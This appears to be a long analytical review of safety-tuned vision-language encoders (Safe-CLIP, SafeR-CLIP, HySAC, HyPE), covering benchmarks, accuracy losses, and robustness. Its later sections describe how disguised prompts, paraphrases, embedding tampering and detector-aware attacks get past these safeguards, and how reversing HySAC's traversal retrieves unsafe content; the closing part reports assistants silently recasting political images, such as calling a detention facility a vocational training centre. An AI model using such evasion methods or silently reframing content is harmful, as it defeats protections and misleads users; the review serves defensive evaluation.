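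The HySAC paper's NudeNet test therefore mostly measures whether captions about theft, drugs or violence retrieve a nude photograph. If the 500 or so relevant captions behaved as they did in the Safe-CLIP paper, they account for only 5.7 of CLIP's 21.8 percentage points and less than one of Safe-CLIP's 7.4. So HySAC's small lead over Safe-CLIP on NudeNet, 3.8% unsafe against 7.4%, is weak evidence of how either model handles a request for nudity. Scoring the 500 captions separately could answer that.

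The SafeR-CLIP figures are harder to explain, partly because Yousaf and colleagues don't say how many unsafe photographs they used or whether they matched captions to sources. More unsafe photographs would raise the rates for caption queries. They wouldn't raise the rates for photograph queries, because the pool for those queries doesn't include the photographs, yet CLIP's rate on SMID still rises from about 41% to 96.3%.

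Something else must also differ. Yousaf and colleagues define their measure as the fraction of retrieved items that are unsafe, but they don't say how many results they count per query. If they counted a query as a failure whenever any of several results was unsafe, all six rates would rise. Differences in the distractors could also contribute. The Safe-CLIP paper describes its 10,000 LAION images only as randomly selected, so some of them may be unsafe. The test would count those as safe results, so a team that screened its sample more carefully would report higher unsafe rates.

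The unsafe rates for caption queries on NudeNet, 3.8% for HySAC and 27.0% for SafeR-CLIP, therefore don't show that HySAC is seven times safer. Comparing each model with CLIP in its own paper doesn't make the results comparable either. On NudeNet, Safe-CLIP cuts CLIP's unsafe rate by 85% in its own paper, 66% in the HySAC paper and 57% in the SafeR-CLIP paper. The 57% figure comes from a retrained copy of Safe-CLIP, but the first two papers use the same method and their figures still differ by 19 points.

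Comparisons within the SafeR-CLIP paper are sounder. SafeR-CLIP returned fewer unsafe results than the retrained Safe-CLIP in all six tests. For caption queries, the rate fell from 43.1% to 27.0% on NudeNet, from 41.1% to 37.2% on the web images and from 26.6% to 16.9% on SMID. For photograph queries, the clearest improvement was on SMID, from 14.2% to 3.1%. Fine-tuning CLIP on safe data alone left the NudeNet rate for captions at 97.0%, so the redirection losses produced nearly all of the improvement there. Yousaf and colleagues didn't test HySAC, so neither paper directly compares the two newer models on real photographs.

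### NSFWCaps

Unsafe-to-safe recall does measure relevance, but ViSU's mismatched pairs make it unreliable there. Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps to avoid this problem.

The researchers started from NoCaps, a set of captioned photographs that includes many objects absent from COCO. They used the language model LLaMA-3-70B to add something from the twenty unsafe categories to each caption while keeping the rest of the scene, then made a picture of each edited caption with an image generator, which gave about 4,500 pairs. They discarded images that NudeNet or Q16 didn't classify as unsafe, then kept the pairs with the most similar captions in each category, 1,000 in all. In a typical pair, the safe caption describes a vase of white flowers on a table, and the unsafe one adds a handgun next to the vase. The researchers chose the pairs using JINA-CLIP, whose similarity scores also put them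 closer than ViSU's pairs, so those scores partly reflect the selection.

The table gives recall at 1 on NSFWCaps, in percent.

| Model | Safe caption to its photograph | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.6 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe data only | 78.9 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 76.6 | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 81.8 | 79.5 | 72.3 |

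SafeR-CLIP finds the right photograph for 79.5% of unsafe captions, which is the strongest published evidence that redirected results can be relevant. The figure for safe captions is 81.8%, so adding a handgun to the sentence hardly affects whether the model finds the vase. Safe-CLIP does nearly as well on safe captions but finds the right photograph for fewer than half as many unsafe ones.

These scores are much higher than those on ViSU partly because the pool has 2,000 images instead of 10,000. Dividing each model's score for unsafe captions by its score for safe ones roughly corrects for this. SafeR-CLIP's ratio rises from 54% on ViSU to 97% on NSFWCaps, and Safe-CLIP's rises from 30% to 46%. Both models gain from the closer pairs, but SafeR-CLIP gains much more.

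One reason may be that the test suits SafeR-CLIP's nearest-caption rule. The researchers selected NSFWCaps pairs for similarity, so the nearest safe caption is more likely to be the official partner there than on ViSU. The test is still fair to the extent that a user would want the vase without the gun.

But the selection also removed the queries that are hardest to redirect. Nearly all the published examples describe an ordinary scene with something unsafe added, such as a woman beside a car with cocaine on the bonnet, or a ship in port after a bombing. A model can succeed on these by ignoring the added words. If someone searches for only "handgun", ignoring the unsafe part leaves no query, and NSFWCaps doesn't show what SafeR-CLIP would return. People looking for unsafe material presumably name it directly more often than they describe a scene around it.

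NSFWCaps also shares a weakness with ViSU. Both teams made their unsafe images with the same version of Stable Diffusion, adapted for unsafe content, so an encoder could still recognise an unsafe image by its synthetic look. Testing on NSFWCaps shows how an encoder handles new objects and a different caption writer, but not how it handles a new kind of image.

Neither paper reports a HySAC score on NSFWCaps. HySAC might do well, because a vase next to a handgun is a special case of a vase, which is the relation its hierarchy assumes. Other researchers would have to recreate part of the benchmark to find out, since Yousaf and colleagues planned to release the unsafe captions but not the images.

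### The loss of general ability

Researchers usually check a model's general ability with zero-shot classification, in which the model classifies images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. Yousaf and colleagues used eleven datasets. Five are versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and the others cover pets, flowers, cars, textures, human actions and general objects. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy for flowers, in percent.

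| Model | Average of eleven datasets | 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe data only | 67.3 | 60.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 43.6 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Safe-CLIP's error rate rises from one in four to nearly one in two. The table uses the retrained copy of Safe-CLIP, but an unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, because D'Incà and colleagues also found a loss of about 18 points over 17 datasets.

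Part of the loss comes from fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning on ViSU's safe half without redirection lowers the score by 7.0 points. If the losses from fine-tuning and redirection simply add up, redirection accounts for the remaining 15.1 points of Safe-CLIP's loss and 7.1 points of SafeR-CLIP's, so SafeR-CLIP roughly halves the loss from redirection.

The safe-only model dropped 7 points even though it trained only with the losses meant to preserve CLIP's abilities. Those losses hold the embeddings of COCO's photographs and captions in place, but COCO captions rarely distinguish one species of flower from another, so nothing stops the embeddings of "foxglove" and "snapdragon" from drifting together. An obvious thing to try is applying the preservation losses to a broader collection of safe pictures, which wouldn't require more unsafe data.

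Retrieval tests on COCO photographs do not show this damage. A developer who tested only how well safe captions retrieve their matching photographs on ViSU would think Safe-CLIP was better than the original CLIP.

Each of SafeR-CLIP's changes recovers some accuracy. Replacing the batch of wrong answers with a single unsafe one raises average accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, choosing the nearest safe caption raises it to 58.6%, and training from easy pairs to hard ones raises it to 60.2%. The first change contributes most, which supports the claim that Safe-CLIP's false negatives reduce its accuracy. Yousaf and colleagues also found that SafeR-CLIP's weights stay closer to CLIP's throughout training, which they suggest explains its better accuracy.

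A stronger starting model seems to lose less. SigLIP fell from 83.8% to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's training, a drop of 7.2 points, which is about half the drop the same training caused in CLIP. With Safe-CLIP's training, SigLIP fell to 71.3%.

### HySAC's five datasets

HySAC has no reported score for the full set of eleven datasets. Poppi and colleagues tested it on five datasets, and only one of them, the general-object dataset Caltech-101, is among the eleven. The figures are accuracy in percent, and the averages are calculated from the published results.

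| Dataset | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object and animal) | 95.6 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| VOC (everyday objects) | 78.3 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 83.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| KITTI (driving scenes) | 21.7 | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| CLEVR (computer-drawn shapes) | 19.4 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Average | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.7 |

Poppi and colleagues conclude that their safety training doesn't hurt performance on other tasks. HySAC holds up on these five datasets, but so does Safe-CLIP, whose average is the same as CLIP's. Since Safe-CLIP loses 22 points on the eleven datasets, the five evidently don't reveal the kind of damage that matters here. Their tasks either involve broad categories or are ones that even CLIP mostly gets wrong, and none tests fine distinctions such as those between flowers or car models. More than half of HySAC's gain in the average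 comes from KITTI, where all three models score below 33%.

HySAC's retrieval results are also limited to everyday photographs with descriptive captions, much like the ones it trained on. It returns the right COCO photograph among its first five results for 75.1% of captions, compared with 61.1% for CLIP, and it also outperforms CLIP on two collections from the photo site Flickr. As on ViSU, the versions trained with MERU's or HyCoCLIP's losses did about as well, so HySAC's safety hierarchy isn't responsible for the improvement.

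HySAC trains for a long time without a frozen copy of CLIP to hold its safe embeddings in place, which is some reason to expect a loss on the eleven datasets. It wouldn't be surprising if the loss were at least as large as the 7 points from safe-only fine-tuning. Testing this requires only HySAC's released model and public datasets.

### The cost in assistants and image generators

Systems that use the encoder lose less accuracy than the encoder itself loses at classification. Yousaf and colleagues put their retrained SigLIP encoder into the assistant LLaVA-OneVision, which they did not retrain, and ran three standard tests of its answers about images. The score fell from 81.8 to 78.0 on MMBench, which covers a broad range of visual questions, and from 43.2 to 41.3 on MMMU, which uses college-level problems. On POPE, which checks whether the assistant reports objects that aren't in the image,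 it fell from 89.1 to 87.7. An operator might accept these losses in return for halving the rate of unsafe descriptions of nude photographs.

The original LLaVA also described harmless pictures of objects outside COCO slightly less well when its encoder was replaced. BLEU-4, which measures the overlap between a generated caption and human ones, fell from 15.9 to 14.6 with SafeR-CLIP's encoder and to 13.9 with Safe-CLIP's. The safe-only encoder scored 15.0, so part of the loss again comes from fine-tuning on ViSU. In one published example, the assistant describes a group of people on a golf course when it uses CLIP's encoder, but describes them as holding golf clubs on "a grassy field" when it uses SafeR-CLIP's.

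Redirection seems able to keep descriptions of unsafe photographs relevant. For a photograph of a man exposing himself beside a car, LLaVA with SafeR-CLIP's encoder describes the man, the cowboy hat and the car but omits the nudity. It also describes him as wearing a cowboy outfit and enjoying a relaxed moment. The description is safe but misleading, which would matter to a blind user or a content moderator.

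Yousaf and colleagues measured how well Stable Diffusion's images matched 1,644 harmless prompts. The average CLIP similarity was 0.234 with SafeR-CLIP's text encoder and 0.231 with Safe-CLIP's. The two methods did about equally well, but the paper gives no score for the original encoder, so the results don't show how much either one weakened the match between image and prompt.

### Can Stable Diffusion use HySAC's encoder?

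Researchers disagree about whether HySAC's encoder can work in existing image generators, as Safe-CLIP's and SafeR-CLIP's do. Poppi and colleagues expected that Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the network that turns noise into a picture, would need adapting. Yousaf and colleagues call hyperbolic approaches "currently incompatible with downstream applications". Maljkovic and colleagues used the encoder in Stable Diffusion without adapting the U-Net and judged it suitable.

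Much of the disagreement arises because the systems use different vectors. CLIP's text encoder divides a prompt into 77 positions, fills the unused ones with padding, and computes a vector for each position. Retrieval uses only one summary vector for the whole prompt, and HySAC applies its exponential map to that vector. Stable Diffusion uses the vectors for all the positions. In HySAC these remain flat vectors with the same number of dimensions as CLIP's, so they fit into the generator without conversion.

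Fitting in isn't enough, because fine-tuning has changed what the vectors contain. Maljkovic and colleagues checked this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two encoders arrange the same set of inputs. In its common linear form, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X holds one encoder's vector for an input, each row of Y holds the other's, and both tables have an average of zero. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements have the same shape, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

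| Comparison with CLIP | Overall | Positions with words | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| HySAC | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.924 |

The overall similarity to CLIP, 0.907, is the basis for calling HySAC's encoder suitable, but it mostly reflects the padding. The paper counts 7 positions with words and 65 with padding, and averaging their scores with those weights gives 0.910, close to the overall figure. On the words, HySAC's similarity to CLIP is only 0.781, while Safe-CLIP's is 0.993. The padding matters somewhat because its vectors can carry meaning from the words before it, but HySAC has clearly moved much further than Safe-CLIP from the embeddings Stable Diffusion was trained on.

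CKA is also a weak test of compatibility. Applying the same rotation to all of CLIP's vectors would leave the score at 1, because the vectors' positions relative to each other wouldn't change. But Stable Diffusion's weights depend on the vectors' particular directions, so after the rotation its pictures would no longer match any of the prompts. A more direct test would compare pictures generated with the two encoders from the same harmless prompts. Maljkovic and colleagues counted exposed body parts in their generated pictures, which shows that the generator ran and could produce human figures, but not how closely the pictures matched the prompts.

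"Incompatible" is therefore too strong, at least for the text encoder. But running HySAC's encoder in Stable Diffusion doesn't give the generator HySAC's redirection, because traversal moves the summary vector towards the origin and Stable Diffusion doesn't use that vector. An operator can't shorten the vectors for individual positions instead, because HySAC's training doesn't arrange those by distance from the origin. Poppi and colleagues propose, as future work, an adaptation meant to let traversal act on an unsafe prompt before the image is generated. Until someone builds it, HySAC can redirect searches, but an operator who wants to redirect image generation has to use Safe-CLIP or one of its successors.

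## How redirection holds up against hostile queries

Someone who searches in Spanish or words a request oddly may confuse a redirecting system by accident, but an adversary does it deliberately and can keep trying after each failure. If a system returned an unsafe picture for 5% of disguised queries, and each attempt were independent, an adversary who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. An operator might accept a 5% failure rate for honest users, but a system with that rate would offer little protection against a determined adversary.

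### Unusual queries from honest users

HyPE flags prompts that lie too far from the origin of HySAC's space. It missed more unsafe captions when Maljkovic and colleagues translated ViSU's test set, flagging 98% in English, 90% in Spanish, 87% in French and 84% in Italian. Nobody had disguised these captions. The researchers expect that training HyPE on the new languages would help.

Redirection also works less well on unfamiliar subjects. In the ShieldCLIP tests, Poppi and colleagues searched with unsafe captions from ViSUv2, which covers a broader range of harm than ViSU. HySAC's first result was harmful for 32.1% of these captions, compared with 18.7% of ViSU's. Safe-CLIP's rate rose from 51.4% to 62.9%. Unfamiliar subjects may not explain the whole increase, because the ViSUv2 test left out generated items that classifiers had labelled harmless. Plain CLIP's rate also rose, from 90.9%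 to 95.2%.

In the same tests, HySAC's harmful rate was 74.9% when the queries were ViSU's unsafe images. This is hard to reconcile with the HySAC paper, where the paired safe caption ranked first for 42.1% of unsafe images, so harmful captions could have ranked first for at most 57.9%. The ShieldCLIP team may have searched without traversal or used a different target distance.

SafeR-CLIP's results depended heavily on whether the query was a caption or a photograph. Unsafe captions retrieved no harmful pictures from any of the three collections of real photographs. But when the queries were NudeNet photographs, the first caption retrieved was harmful 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.6% for plain CLIP. For SMID photographs the rate was 52.7%, although Yousaf and colleagues had reported 3.1% in their own tests. Operators who let people search by picture should test those searches separately.

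### Ready-made attacks on Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP

Researchers have published several sets of disguised prompts that get past the safety measures of image generators. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran four of these sets, along with undisguised sexual prompts from I2P, through Stable Diffusion v1.4 with different defences. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity.

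| Defence | MMA | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Undisguised (I2P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 42.7 | 98.1 | 82.4 | 34.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 25.2 | 17.7 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 24.0 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 24.6 | 16.1 | 73.8 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| DES | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| SAGE | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Averaged over all five sets, the attack success rate fell from 67.6% to 38.1% with Safe-CLIP and 35.1% with SafeR-CLIP, but prompts from Ring-A-Bell still succeed about two times in three.

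DES and SAGE, the method the paper introduces, also retrain only the text encoder, so that choice alone doesn't explain Safe-CLIP's weakness. DES sends unsafe prompts to a distant safe point instead of a closely related one, and SAGE adds terms to DES that keep harmless prompts in their usual arrangement. The comparison somewhat favours DES and SAGE because the test counts only nudity and they were trained specifically on sexual content, whereas Safe-CLIP's training covered twenty categories.

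Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP also follow harmless prompts less faithfully than the other models. On TIFA, which measures whether a generated picture contains the right objects, colours and numbers of things, they scored 60.1 and 60.7, compared with 76.3 for the original model, 71.6 for DES and 75.4 for SAGE.

The study shares several authors with SafeR-CLIP, so it is an independent test only of Safe-CLIP, and its authors were also promoting a competing method. The ShieldCLIP paper, which shares authors with Safe-CLIP, reports lower rates of harmful output for both encoders. For Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues found rates of 8.0% on MMA, 11.7% on SneakyPrompt and 21.3% on Ring-A-Bell. Their undefended generator also produced harmful output less often, at 41.7% on MMA, so the two teams probably used different selections of prompts. All the paper's Ring-A-Bell percentages are multiples of 1/80,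 which suggests a very small test. With 80 cases, SafeR-CLIP's 25.0% and Safe-CLIP's 21.3% would differ by only three.

ShieldCLIP kept the rate at or below 1.3% on all three sets, about the same as DES. Like Safe-CLIP, ShieldCLIP redirects unsafe prompts to related safe targets, so this approach doesn't necessarily make an encoder easy to attack. But no independent team seems to have tested ShieldCLIP yet.

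None of these tests used prompts tailored to Safe-CLIP or SafeR-CLIP. This probably makes the encoders look stronger than they are, because a prompt disguised for one encoder may not work on another. An adversary who could study the retrained encoder would presumably do better. Yousaf, Ghosh and their co-authors ran a stronger attack of this kind on SAGE, but not on Safe-CLIP or SafeR-CLIP. Between 1.3% and 2.3% of attempts succeeded, depending on the classifier.

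### Tampering with HySAC's encoder

Maljkovic and colleagues provide the main evidence on HySAC. They put its text encoder into Stable Diffusion, gave it ViSU's safe captions, and simulated an adversary who altered the encoder's output before it reached the generator. The number of exposed body parts in the images rose sharply, and they call the encoder highly vulnerable. When HyPE screened the altered embeddings, the number fell to zero.

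The researchers didn't run the same attack on CLIP or Safe-CLIP, so the test doesn't show that HySAC is more vulnerable than other encoders. The result is not surprising, because a generator that follows whatever embedding it receives will also follow a harmful one.

The attacker in this test also needs access to the system's internals, which someone typing into a search box doesn't have. People who run the model on their own machines have that access, but they can also delete HyPE. The protection is therefore most useful to a company whose own system has been partly compromised. The company would have to place the check after the point where tampering could occur, because a filter that checked only the typed sentence would find a harmless caption and let it through.

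### Disguised prompts and paraphrases

Most adversaries can change only the words of a query. Maljkovic and colleagues tested HyPE on two sets of disguised prompts. HyPE flagged 93% of the first set, which they based on MMA and made with full access to HySAC's text encoder. It flagged 67% of the second set, which started from ViSU's unsafe captions and targeted ordinary Stable Diffusion and a simple word filter.

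HyPE probably did better against the attack on its own encoder because that attack was designed only to give a disguised prompt the same meaning, in HySAC's space, as the harmful original. A successfully disguised prompt therefore lies about as far from the origin as the original did, and this distance is what HyPE checks. HyPE had flagged 92% of the undisguised MMA prompts, so the disguise made no real difference. On ViSU, disguising the prompts reduced the rate from 98% to 67%.

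Other detectors were less consistent. GuardT2I, for example, flagged only 10% of the disguised MMA prompts. On ViSU it flagged 71%, slightly more than HyPE, but its precision of 0.42 means it also flagged nearly all the harmless prompts.

The researchers then paraphrased the prompts automatically, choosing the paraphrases separately for each detector according to its verdicts. HyPE flagged 67% of ViSU's unsafe prompts at the milder of two settings and 58% at the stronger one. NSFW-Classifier flagged 65% and 57%, and the three other detectors in this test caught none. On NSFW56k, HyPE normally misses about 1% of prompts, but it missed 27% of the paraphrases at the milder setting and 32% at the stronger one.

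This adversary needed only the detector's verdicts. A public service that visibly refuses queries reveals those verdicts, so operators have reason to limit repeated attempts and to look for many similar queries from one account.

### An adversary who knows the detector

In the hardest test, the simulated adversary knew both HySAC's encoder and HyPE's radius. The attack balanced two goals, preserving a prompt's harmful meaning and staying inside the radius. Maljkovic and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ViSU prompts with increasing weight on the second goal.

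| Weight on evasion | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 12% |

The researchers argue that the prompts that escape detection have lost most of their harmful meaning. If so, the result in the last row isn't a serious failure, because a detector should let harmless prompts through. They conclude that HyPE reliably detects prompts that remain malicious, even in the worst case.

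The evidence for this is thin. It consists of six versions of a single prompt about naked people with blood on them. The version with no weight on evasion still mentions blood and bodies, and the version with the most weight mentions neither. But all six are mostly word fragments, so a reader can't tell what an image generator would produce from them.

The generated pictures are more relevant. The paper's main text compares one picture made at a weight of 0.1 with one made at 1, and an appendix adds a few more. These examples support the claim that heavy evasion can make the output less harmful, but they are too few and too selected to show how often this happens.

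The middle of the table matters most. At a weight of 0.5, about 650 of the 1,000 prompts escape detection. If one in ten of those still produced an unsafe picture, the adversary would have about 65 successes. At a weight of 0.1, about 30 prompts escape, so the adversary could have no more than about 30 successes. To test their reply, the researchers would have to count the prompts at each setting that both escaped HyPE and produced an unsafe picture. They don't report that count or how similar the escaping prompts remained to the originals, although the attack computed that similarity as it ran.

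HyPE's other results also count against the reply that a prompt must lose its harmful meaning to evade HyPE. HyPE missed a third of the undisguised I2P prompts, so a harmful prompt can lie inside the radius. The paraphrasing test also counts against the reply if the paraphrases kept their meaning, as Maljkovic and colleagues say the method is designed to ensure. If they didn't, the test is weak evidence of HyPE's resistance to attack.

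"Worst case" also overstates the strength of this adversary. Each attack stopped after ten rounds of adjustment, and a longer one might have preserved more of the meaning. HyPE still makes an attack harder, and it resisted paraphrasing better than the four detectors tested alongside it, but queries it passes may still be harmful.

### Why the designs fail differently

If an operator applies HySAC's traversal to every query, an adversary has no detector to evade but still controls the query's direction. The search can return an unsafe picture if one lies close to that direction and not too far from the origin. HySAC's results as an image classifier show that it places some unsafe pictures at distances meant for safe ones. The operator can look for these misplaced pictures before opening the collection to users, but a collection that accepts uploads would need continual checks.

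This argument rests on the design alone, because no hostile test of HySAC's traversal appears to have been published. The HySAC paper's supplement has a "robustness evaluation", but in it Poppi and colleagues measure ordinary retrieval and classification. The tampering test used Stable Diffusion, which doesn't use the vector that traversal moves. A first test would be fairly easy, since Maljkovic and colleagues have already made disguised prompts for HySAC's text encoder. Someone could search a mixed collection with those prompts, with traversal switched on, and count the unsafe results.

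If the operator redirected or rewrote only the queries that HyPE flags, a third of the disguised ViSU prompts would get an ordinary search. *PromptSafe* (2025) gives an example from image generation, a defence that adjusts its strength to how harmful a prompt looks. It held up well against 200 disguised prompts, but adversaries who knew the design could make harmful prompts score low, which weakened the defence against them.

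Fixed redirection also has no detector to fool, but it depends on the encoder's training data. The encoder learns to move certain kinds of sentences, and a sentence unlike any of them may stay close to its original CLIP position. The results for the undisguised I2P prompts fit this explanation. Safe-CLIP reduced their success rate by less than a third, but reduced the rate for the disguised MMA prompts by more than two-thirds. A prompt's difference from the training captions evidently matters more than whether it is deliberately hostile.

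Broader training data should help, as ViSUv2 did for Safe-CLIP on I2P prompts. Developers can also include attacks in the training, as AdvUnlearn does. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, attacks on AdvUnlearn had an average success rate of only 0.4%, but its TIFA score fell to 63.1.

Preserving CLIP's arrangement of meanings can make unsafe content accessible again. When Yousaf and colleagues trained SAGE to keep harmless prompts near their original neighbours, without a safeguard against restoring unsafe associations, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell rose from 2.8% to 14.0%. Developers who try to make redirected results more relevant should therefore repeat their attack tests after each change.

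The alternatives also have a mixed record. Among methods that remove concepts from image generators, the average attack success rate in these tests was 2.5% for STEREO, 7.4% for MACE and 18.1% for RECE. Classifiers that refuse prompts let through between 6% and 40% of disguised prompts in a similar set of attacks.

An image search operator could run traversal on every query and add a detector that refuses the most obviously unsafe ones. HyPE would be a convenient choice, but it uses the same text encoder as traversal, so one weakness in that encoder could affect both. A detector with a separately trained encoder would be less likely to fail on the same queries as traversal.

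## What users and operators can see

An operator who runs traversal or a detector also has to decide whom to tell. Transparency can mean that developers can inspect how the system handles a query, that operators can audit its decisions and change the policy, or that users know when the system has changed their query. A design can offer one of these without the others. For example, HyPS shows developers which words triggered the detector, but users see those words only if the operator displays them.

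| Design | What a developer can inspect | What an operator can audit and set | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed redirection | The training pairs, but not why a new query lands where it does | No record of which queries moved; a new policy needs retraining | Nothing by default |
| Traversal | A query's distance from the origin, and the results at each distance | Can log distances and change the target; a new definition of "unsafe" needs retraining | Nothing by default |
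| Rewriting | The flagged words and the new sentence | Can log both sentences and change the replacement rules | The new sentence, if the operator shows it |
| Removal | Which weights changed, but only partly what they encode | No record of affected queries; a new policy needs a new edit | Nothing by default |
| Refusal | The classifier's score, but often not its reasons | Can log refusals, adjust the threshold and hear appeals | Usually that the system blocked the query |

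The last column depends mostly on the interface. Even a refusal can go unnoticed if the search engine shows the same empty page as when nothing matches.

Fixed redirection gives an operator the least information. The nearest-caption rule of Yousaf and colleagues helps a little, because a developer can read the list of unsafe captions and their chosen targets and correct bad targets. The list doesn't cover new queries, but an operator could run those through both the original CLIP text encoder and the retrained one. Safe-CLIP is trained to keep safe captions at their original positions, so a large shift between the two encoders would suggest that the retrained one had redirected the query. The operator could then log the query or show a notice.

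### HySAC's claim to be interpretable

Poppi and colleagues say HySAC makes content moderation more interpretable and gives users more control over the system and more insight into its behaviour. They point to the distance from the origin, which separates safe from unsafe content, and to the paths along which an unsafe query's results become safer.

The distance is easy to read and to log. A moderator who sees that one query lies at 0.56 and another at 0.50 knows which one HySAC treats as less safe. But the moderator can't tell from 0.56 whether the query concerned a weapon, a nude or a racist insult, or which part of it mattered. The distance also depends on the type of input as well as its safety, because HySAC places images farther out than captions of the same kind. And because the distance isn't a probability, it doesn't show on its own how much a difference of 0.01 can matter.

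Other systems record a category for each unsafe prompt. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a program that sorts unsafe prompts into three groups before rewriting them: explicit content, conflict with values, and harmful intent. The language model that rewrites the prompts has separate instructions for each group, and a new prompt is used only if it passes another safety check. An operator can count the cases in each group and correct one set of instructions without changing the others. The groups are broad, though, and the published rule doesn't specify which one applies when a prompt is both explicit and in conflict with values.

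HySAC could also supply a category, because a query's direction from the origin still reflects its meaning. The operator could compare the query with a list of labelled unsafe captions and report, for example, that it most resembles those about weapons. Plain CLIP could do the same, so this benefit would not come from the hierarchy.

To trace paths from unsafe images to safer captions, Poppi and colleagues searched ViSU's test captions, 748 captions from the stock-photo site Pexels, and 402 words from a public list of offensive terms. They also traced paths from unsafe images to safe images. In a third set of paths, which started from safe images, the captions grew more general as the query approached the origin.

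The project's web page, *HySAC*, presents the paths as an illustration of how the model balances safety and relevance. The researchers report no measurement over the whole test set to show that the paths are more than an illustration. The mix of captions may also have shaped the result. If the Pexels captions are shorter and vaguer than ViSU's, they would tend to appear near the origin and make the path seem to move from the specific to the general.

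A path also doesn't explain an individual search result, because in an ordinary search HySAC moves the query straight to one target distance. The path shows what the search would have returned at other distances, which helps an operator choose the target. It is less suitable for users because it begins with the unsafe results that the operator wanted to keep from them.

Poppi and colleagues didn't test whether the distances or paths help anyone understand the system. A study could show people several paths and then ask them to predict whether HySAC would redirect a new query successfully. If they predicted no better than people who had seen only the final results, the paths would not have improved their understanding. An automated test could measure how often the results along a path switch back from safe to unsafe, and how often a path reaches a safe caption unrelated to the image.

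### Searching for unsafe content on purpose

Poppi and colleagues directed traversal towards unsafe content and searched two pools, one containing only unsafe items and the other containing both safe and unsafe items. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the paired unsafe item ranked first.

| Model | Unsafe caption, unsafe images only | Unsafe caption, mixed images | Unsafe image, unsafe captions only | Unsafe image, mixed captions |
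|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 67.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 58.0 | 47.7 | 56.0 | 32.1 |
| HySAC | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 80.5 |

Adding 5,000 safe images to the pool lowers HySAC's score by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.7 for CLIP and 10.3 for Safe-CLIP. With this setting, safe images rarely interfere with HySAC's results, which would help a content moderator who wants to find every violent picture in a collection.

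HySAC's lead over CLIP in the unsafe-only pools probably has little to do with the hierarchy. HySAC was trained on ViSU's unsafe captions and their matching images, while CLIP was not. This comparison omits the hyperbolic models that Poppi and colleagues also fine-tuned on ViSU, so the table can't show how much of the lead comes from training on similar data. The paper reports no comparable search for real unsafe photographs.

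A tool that lets moderators find unsafe pictures also lets other users find them. Poppi and colleagues respond that retaining knowledge of unsafe content makes a model more accountable, and that organisations can block unsafe retrieval entirely. They also say the released implementation would not support traversal towards unsafe areas.

The objection is that anyone with the model's weights can use it to retrieve unsafe content. Traversal is a short calculation on the encoder's output, and the paper gives the formula. To reverse it, a user needs a larger target distance, which they can estimate by embedding a few hundred unsafe images and taking the average. They may not need to do this, since an unsafe query already starts out among the unsafe items. Leaving a function out of the released code therefore stops casual misuse but not someone who can write a few lines of code. The Safe-CLIP paper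 makes much the same argument for putting the protection in the weights.

HySAC makes it somewhat more convenient to sort a large scraped dataset for unsafe material, but it doesn't create a new kind of danger, because an adversary could already do much of this without it. The original CLIP is public and finds most of the unsafe images in the mixed pool. Safe-CLIP has the right image among its first ten results for 80.0% of captions, so fixed redirection also leaves much of the capability in place. An encoder can only find images that are already in a collection.

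The restriction also disadvantages legitimate users. If the released code really omits traversal towards unsafe areas, a moderator who downloads it doesn't get the function behind the paper's best moderation results. An organisation that hosts the model itself has a better option, which is to keep the weights private, redirect ordinary users' queries, and give trained moderators accounts that use a different target distance and log every search. With Safe-CLIP, it would have to run a second encoder and index for the moderators.

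### Results that hide the change

Suppose a historian searches a newspaper archive for photographs of a massacre, and the search engine redirects the query to peaceful street scenes from the same town. Without a notice, the historian may conclude that the archive has no photographs of the massacre. A refusal would be more annoying but less misleading. The same applies to a journalist checking whether a picture is authentic, or a researcher counting how often a dataset shows a certain kind of abuse.

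Silent substitution already occurs in assistants that describe pictures, most clearly with political content. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, seven of them from China, on politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the detention camps in Xinjiang. They counted explicit refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's official account. One such answer described a column of tanks as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

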